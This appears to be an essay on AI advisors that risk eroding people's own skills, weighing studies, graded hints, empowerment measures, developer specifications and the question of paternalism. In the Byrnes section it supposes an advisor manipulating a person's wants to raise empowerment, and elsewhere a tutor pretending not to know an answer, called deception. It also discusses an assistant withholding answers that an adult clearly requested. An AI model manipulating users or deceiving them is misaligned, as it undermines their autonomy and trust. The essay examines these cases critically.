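Srivastava and colleagues first tried it on simulated students, programs that learned by trial and error to land a spacecraft. After 300 attempts, programs trained this way landed better on their own than those trained with any of three other kinds of help or with no help.

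They then put 60 people, mostly university students, in a driving simulator for about an hour. Half raced and half practised parallel parking. For each task, ten people practised with the new method, ten with blending and ten alone. Everyone drove without help before and after practising.

Racers who had used the new method improved their unassisted lap times about five times as much as those who had used blending. In parking, the method's advantage over blending was more than sevenfold from a starting angle that nobody had practised, but less clear from the practised angle. Compared with people who practised alone, racers using the method had fewer than half as many collisions during practice, and their driving became smoother and more like an expert's.

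But the people who practised alone improved their lap times more, and the researchers had asked for a fast lap. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that this group fixed on lap time and neglected other aspects of good driving. The groups were tiny, the final test came straight after practice, and a large multiple can mean that the comparison group hardly improved. The human studies also left out the method's last step. The researchers estimated learnability beforehand from other novices and kept it fixed.

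The method makes most sense where mistakes do serious damage, because practising alone on a real racetrack means real crashes. The retired accountant can simply rub out her mistakes, so she has less reason to give up practising alone.

The method has another problem when the advisor is as good as the earring. It gives very hard situations a low learnability only if the learner fails there even with help. With an advisor that can fill in any grid, she never fails, so the gap between her helped and unhelped performance is largest for the puzzles she has no hope of solving herself. These invented numbers illustrate the problem.

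| Puzzle | Chance of finishing alone | With one hint | With the full solution | Gap using the hint | Gap using the solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Within reach | 0.40 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Far too hard | 0.02 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

An advisor that used the last column would keep giving her puzzles that are far too hard. It should instead compare how she does alone with how she does after the smallest hint it can give. This comparison shows which puzzles are within her reach, and those are also the kind on which the chess students lost most by asking for the move.

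Even then, the objective covers only ability. If the accountant doesn't want to improve and only wants to solve this morning's puzzle herself, the formula gives that preference no weight.

### Showing people how they use the help

Another approach is to keep every answer available but try to make people notice what thinking they are handing over to the advisor. Maier and colleagues tested this in August 2026 in an online experiment with 704 UK adults, after registering their hypotheses and analysis. Participants practised ten fraction problems and then did six more without help. By default, the assistant explained how to approach a problem, and it gave the full answer only when explicitly asked.

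Some participants saw feedback after each practice problem, which a language model wrote from their own records. The feedback described how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice and what to watch for in later problems, but it didn't tell them how much help to ask for. Others earned 10 points for a correct answer if they worked alone or with general guidance, 5 if they asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they asked for the full answer. The points had no cash value.

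| Condition | People | Problems on which they asked for the full answer | Test score without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 146 | None | 65% |
| Assistant only | 137 | 18% | 62% |
| Assistant and feedback | 144 | 13% | 67% |
| Assistant and points | 138 | 15% | 58% |
| Assistant, feedback and points | 139 | 10% | 64% |

Feedback roughly halved the odds of asking for a full answer (an odds ratio of 0.47) and raised the odds of getting a test question right by about half (1.51). Both results passed the one-sided tests that Maier and colleagues had registered, which tested only for an improvement, but would narrowly have failed ordinary two-sided tests.

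People who got feedback were about as likely as the others to ask for an answer at least once, but they were less likely to keep asking. After asking for one answer, they asked for the next one 56% of the time, compared with 70% for people without feedback. So the feedback seems to have interrupted a habit. It didn't make people noticeably better at predicting their own test scores, so they may have changed what they did without getting better at judging what they knew.

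The people with feedback did about as well as people who had practised with no assistant, so at best the feedback prevented a loss. There may have been no loss to prevent, because the drop from 65% to 62% could easily be due to chance. Maier and colleagues suspect that the assistant did little harm because people had to ask explicitly for an answer, and most never did.

The test came straight after practice, and people may stop reading such messages after seeing a hundred. Feedback also works by giving people information they lack, so it would probably help the chess students less, since they already knew what they were losing by using the button.

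### When to give a hint and when to withhold it

Designing an assistant to offer guidance before answers is one response to what Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven called the *assistance dilemma* in 2007, the problem of when to give students information and when to withhold it. They reviewed experiments with Cognitive Tutors, teaching programs that comment on each step of a student's work and offer hints on request. Giving a student information saves time and stops her practising mistakes, but lets her skip the work of producing it. If the information is withheld, she has to do that work but may get stuck and learn nothing. They considered the right balance an open problem.

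A small calculation shows what the balance depends on. Suppose a student gains 10 units if she finds the next step of a proof herself and loses 4 if she tries and stays stuck. If her chance of finding it is p, then withholding the step is worth

10p − 4(1 − p) = 14p − 4

on average. Let G be what she would gain from having the step explained. The tutor should withhold it only if 14p − 4 is greater than G, which means that p must be above (G + 4)/14.

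A student who has never seen the method learns a lot from an explanation, so if G is 6 for her, the tutor should explain unless her chance of finding the step is above 71%. A student who knows the method but has overlooked something gains little from hearing it again, so if G is 1, the tutor should wait when her chance is above 36%. Beginners should therefore get explanations sooner, which fits the experiment in which people improved with help that included worked solutions.

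Getting stuck also harms some students more than others. Maier and colleagues cite evidence that withholding answers can demotivate weaker students and make them rely on the system more. If getting stuck does the beginner 10 units of harm instead of 4, the tutor should explain unless her chance of working out the answer herself is above 80%.

Graded hints make the decision to help less drastic, because the tutor can give a little help and see whether it is enough. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that a coding assistant could similarly vary its help, from a single token (a word or symbol) to a line or a whole function.

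The tutor has to estimate p and G from what the student types, and this is the weak point. It could ask for an attempt before each new hint, but a student in a hurry can type any number that comes to mind. The tutor would then underestimate her chance of finding the step and explain too soon.

### Keeping the person's options open

An advisor that doesn't know why somebody does sudoku could still try to keep her capable of many things. *Empowerment* measures how much a person's choices can affect what happens. In the simplest case, somebody who can reliably bring about N different outcomes has an empowerment of log₂ N, so 8 outcomes give 3, and doubling the number of outcomes adds 1. An advisor that aimed to increase empowerment would avoid closing off options, whatever the person wanted them for.

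Unfortunately, a button that reveals solutions also adds an option, since the accountant can still solve the puzzle herself. The chess students with the button had every option the other group had plus one more, but they learned less. To avoid rewarding the advisor for adding such a button, a designer would have to count only what the accountant could do with the advisor switched off. That would protect her skills, but it wouldn't stop the advisor from filling in today's grid, since she could still solve tomorrow's.

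Steven Byrnes (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. Empowerment is supposed to help people get what they want, but other people or an AI system can change what they want. An advisor could therefore empower the accountant by making her want things that are easier to get. To rule this out, a designer needs a principled way to tell good counsel from manipulation, and Byrnes doesn't think anybody has one.

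Byrnes argues that people distinguish empowerment from manipulation by tracing an action back to somebody's free will, which they imagine has no cause of its own. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we attribute the result to Bob's will and treat Ahmed as his instrument. But people's wants do have causes, and the better an AI system can predict a person, the less useful this picture is to it. Byrnes guesses that empowerment, manipulation and similar ideas have no "True Name", a precise definition that would still work when a very capable system pursued it.

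One repair Byrnes considers is to make the AI system indifferent to what the person ends up wanting. It would give her relevant information and leave the rest to her. Byrnes sees much merit in this, but objects that nobody can explain something new and difficult without caring whether the listener understands it, and what people understand affects what they want. An AI mathematics tutor, for example, has to care whether the student sees why a proof works, and seeing it may make her want to do more mathematics.

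A commenter replied that a mind which breaks problems into subproblems must stop its work on one subgoal from overwriting the others, so there may be a natural notion of non-manipulation after all. Byrnes answered that people manage this by keeping the larger goal in mind. The commenter pointed out that people often fail to do so and get caught up in a subgoal that no longer serves its purpose. The accountant does this when she gets stuck and wants only the digit.

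Byrnes worries about AI systems far more capable than today's, and says he isn't commenting on language models. A sudoku tutor doesn't need to settle what free will is to check what the accountant can do alone. Byrnes's objection matters much more when her goals have been replaced, because a measure based on what she wants won't show a loss she no longer minds.

### What developers want from their assistants

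Anthropic and OpenAI have both published long descriptions of how their AI systems should behave. *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, separates a user's "immediate desires" from the "final goals" behind them, much like the difference between stated and real goals. Anthropic wants Claude to interpret a request "neither too literally nor too liberally" and to ask when the request is truly unclear.

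Anthropic accepts that people will rely on Claude, as long as they "would endorse" doing so "on reflection". A user who requests some code, for instance, may have no wish to learn programming. Anthropic says the case is different if the person "has expressed a desire to improve their own abilities", or if Claude can reasonably infer that relying on it isn't in their interest.

Anthropic's standard, that reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, suits the developer who needs an invoice export by Friday. It also suits the junior who took the job partly to learn, provided the junior mentions it. It is less clear when the person is supposed to reflect. Someone who has relied on an advisor for ten years may endorse the arrangement because of how those ten years changed her. Byrnes notes that a brainwashed person would be happy, looking back, to have been brainwashed,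 and so prefers to judge an influence in advance. Anthropic's standard would be safer if it also required people to judge their reliance in advance.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) puts more emphasis on choice. OpenAI writes that "we aim to maximize users’ autonomy and ability to use and customize the tool", as far as is safe and feasible. Autonomy here means being free to use the tool as one likes, so a student can have a great deal of it and still be unable to write a proof without the tool.

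Both documents describe intended behaviour. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution’s ideals". *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) calls OpenAI's document a "north star" that the company is still bringing its systems closer to, and introduces OpenAI's own tests to measure how close they are.

The companies also offer learning modes, including ChatGPT Study Mode, Gemini Guided Learning and Claude Learning Mode. Maier and colleagues say these emphasise guiding questions and support for the learner's own reasoning. The closest independent evidence is the Turkish school experiment, in which a tutor that gave hints prevented the harm caused by the ordinary chatbot but did not improve learning. Researchers set up that tutor for particular lessons, so the results may not apply to commercial study modes. A student at home can also open an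 ordinary chat, and Maier and colleagues cite research showing that students may get round such limits when an unrestricted assistant is available.

### When the person just wants the answer

An advisor that answers "What goes here?" with another question can be infuriating. The person asking may be checking a puzzle grid for print, or may have had enough of the puzzle. She is an adult who asked a clear question, and an advisor that decides she would be better off working for the answer replaces her judgement with its own. This objection, from *paternalism*, is awkward for anyone who wants advisors to leave the thinking to people, because whether to do the thinking is one of the things people can think about.

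The objection applies more strongly to some designs than to others. Maier and colleagues' feedback withholds nothing, hints that end in the answer delay it, and a tutor that never gives the answer overrides the request completely. The strength of the objection also depends on the user's age. Few people think a teacher wrongs a fourteen-year-old by refusing to do the student's homework, and OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced separate principles for users aged 13 to 17 because their developmental needs differ from those of adults.

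There is still a good reason to offer adults a hint first, because they can ask for the answer afterwards but can't forget it once they have heard it. This justifies a short delay, but not a refusal. The advisor should also be open about holding back the answer, since a tutor that pretends not to know it is deceiving the student. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* makes the related point that people need to understand how and why AI is treating them as it does.

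The simplest way to avoid paternalism is to ask whether she wants the answer or a hint. Suppose one person in ten would rather find the digit herself, and minds having it spoiled twenty times as much as anybody minds the question. If the annoyance of being asked counts as 1, asking prevents an average loss of 0.1 × 20 = 2. But asking about all fifty cells would be tiresome, and when she is stuck she may give a reply she wouldn't have given earlier. It is better for the advisor to ask once, before she starts, and remember her reply.

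The advisor could instead infer what she wants from the context. A pasted homework sheet suggests she wants to learn, and a message about a broken payment system at three in the morning suggests she wants it fixed. This saves her from answering a question, but the advisor will sometimes be wrong, and she may never find out that it guessed. Anthropic warns Claude against making too many assumptions about what a user "really" wants. A sensible compromise is to act on the inference when a mistake would be easy to undo and to ask when it wouldn't.

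She can also *set a rule in advance*. On Sunday the accountant might tell the advisor to give her no digits until she has tried for ten minutes, and then only one. If it refuses her on Monday, it is following her own instruction, but it is also refusing a clear request from an adult. OpenAI describes some of its defaults as ones users can override. That approach would respect Monday's request, but a rule she can cancel in one message won't hold when she most needs it. She could instead ask for changes to take effect only the next day, except in an emergency. That keeps her in charge of the rule while protecting it from a passing temptation.

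Finally, the advisor could *charge for help*. The person could then have any answer she was willing to pay for, and nobody would have to guess her reasons. In Maier and colleagues' experiment, however, charging points made people less likely to consult the assistant at all, and it did not clearly reduce requests for full answers or improve test results. Hints were free, but the charge may have made the whole assistant less attractive. Real money might work differently, but it would weigh most on people who have little of it or who most need the help.

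A rule set in advance fits cognition-defined goals best of these four, because the person states the goal while she still has it in mind. It requires her to know what she wants, so an advisor meeting her for the first time should still ask.

### Limits on an advisor that is always right

Readers of Scott Alexander's story proposed limits of this kind, such as gjm11's rule of wearing the earring only a day or two a week. Another reader, ari_rahikkala, described Consequence Glasses, which make bad choices less appealing. At a low setting, they might protect people only from the tricks they were most vulnerable to. An anonymous reader might have worn the glasses if they "included some kind of penalty for using them".

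Such rules are harder to defend when the advisor is never wrong. Suppose it is Wednesday, the earring is in its box, and gjm11 has to decide whether to take a job. The earring's advice would be better than his own idea, so he accepts a worse decision by keeping to the rule, and will do so again next Wednesday.

As with the accountant's two days of puzzles, the rule can still be worth keeping if practice helps him later. Say that wearing the earring for an extra day makes that day better by 1 unit, but makes each of the next 300 days worse by 0.01 units because he has had less practice. Each exception then gains him 1 unit and loses him 3. An earring that counted all of this would tell him to leave it in the box, so its advice would agree with his rule. They would disagree if the earring considered only the decision in front of him, or if he had overestimated the value of practice. In the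 second case, the earring would be right to tell him to drop the rule. He would hear the same words in both cases and have no obvious way to tell which one he was in.

His policy also conflicts with itself if the earring tells him on Tuesday that he would be better off wearing it on Wednesday too. He does as it says on the days he wears it, so he would have to either disobey it or break his schedule. He could fix this by ignoring whatever the earring says about its own use (except "take me off", which he had already promised to obey). He also said he would commit to the policy "by any means at my disposal", which could include giving a friend the key to the box. The chess students' experience suggests he would need something like that, because they pressed the button more each week even though they disliked what it did to their training.

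His other condition was to spend a month without the earring after any advice for which he could see no plausible reason. This would prevent the story's last stage, because nobody can see a plausible reason for contracting the biceps by thirty-five percent. And if wearing the earring part-time was good for him, an earring that knew about the condition would have reason to give only advice he could understand. The protection is limited, because a clever advisor can find a plausible reason for almost anything, and following a reason takes much less thought than coming up with one.

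Neither condition guarantees that he will be happier by the earring's standard. The case for them is stronger if he wants to run his own life, because deciding when to take advice is then part of the thinking he wants to do himself. Letting the earring make that decision, even correctly, would be like letting it tell the accountant the 7. He would have to expect some bad Wednesdays, and according to the chronicle he would regret disobeying any of the earring's advice.
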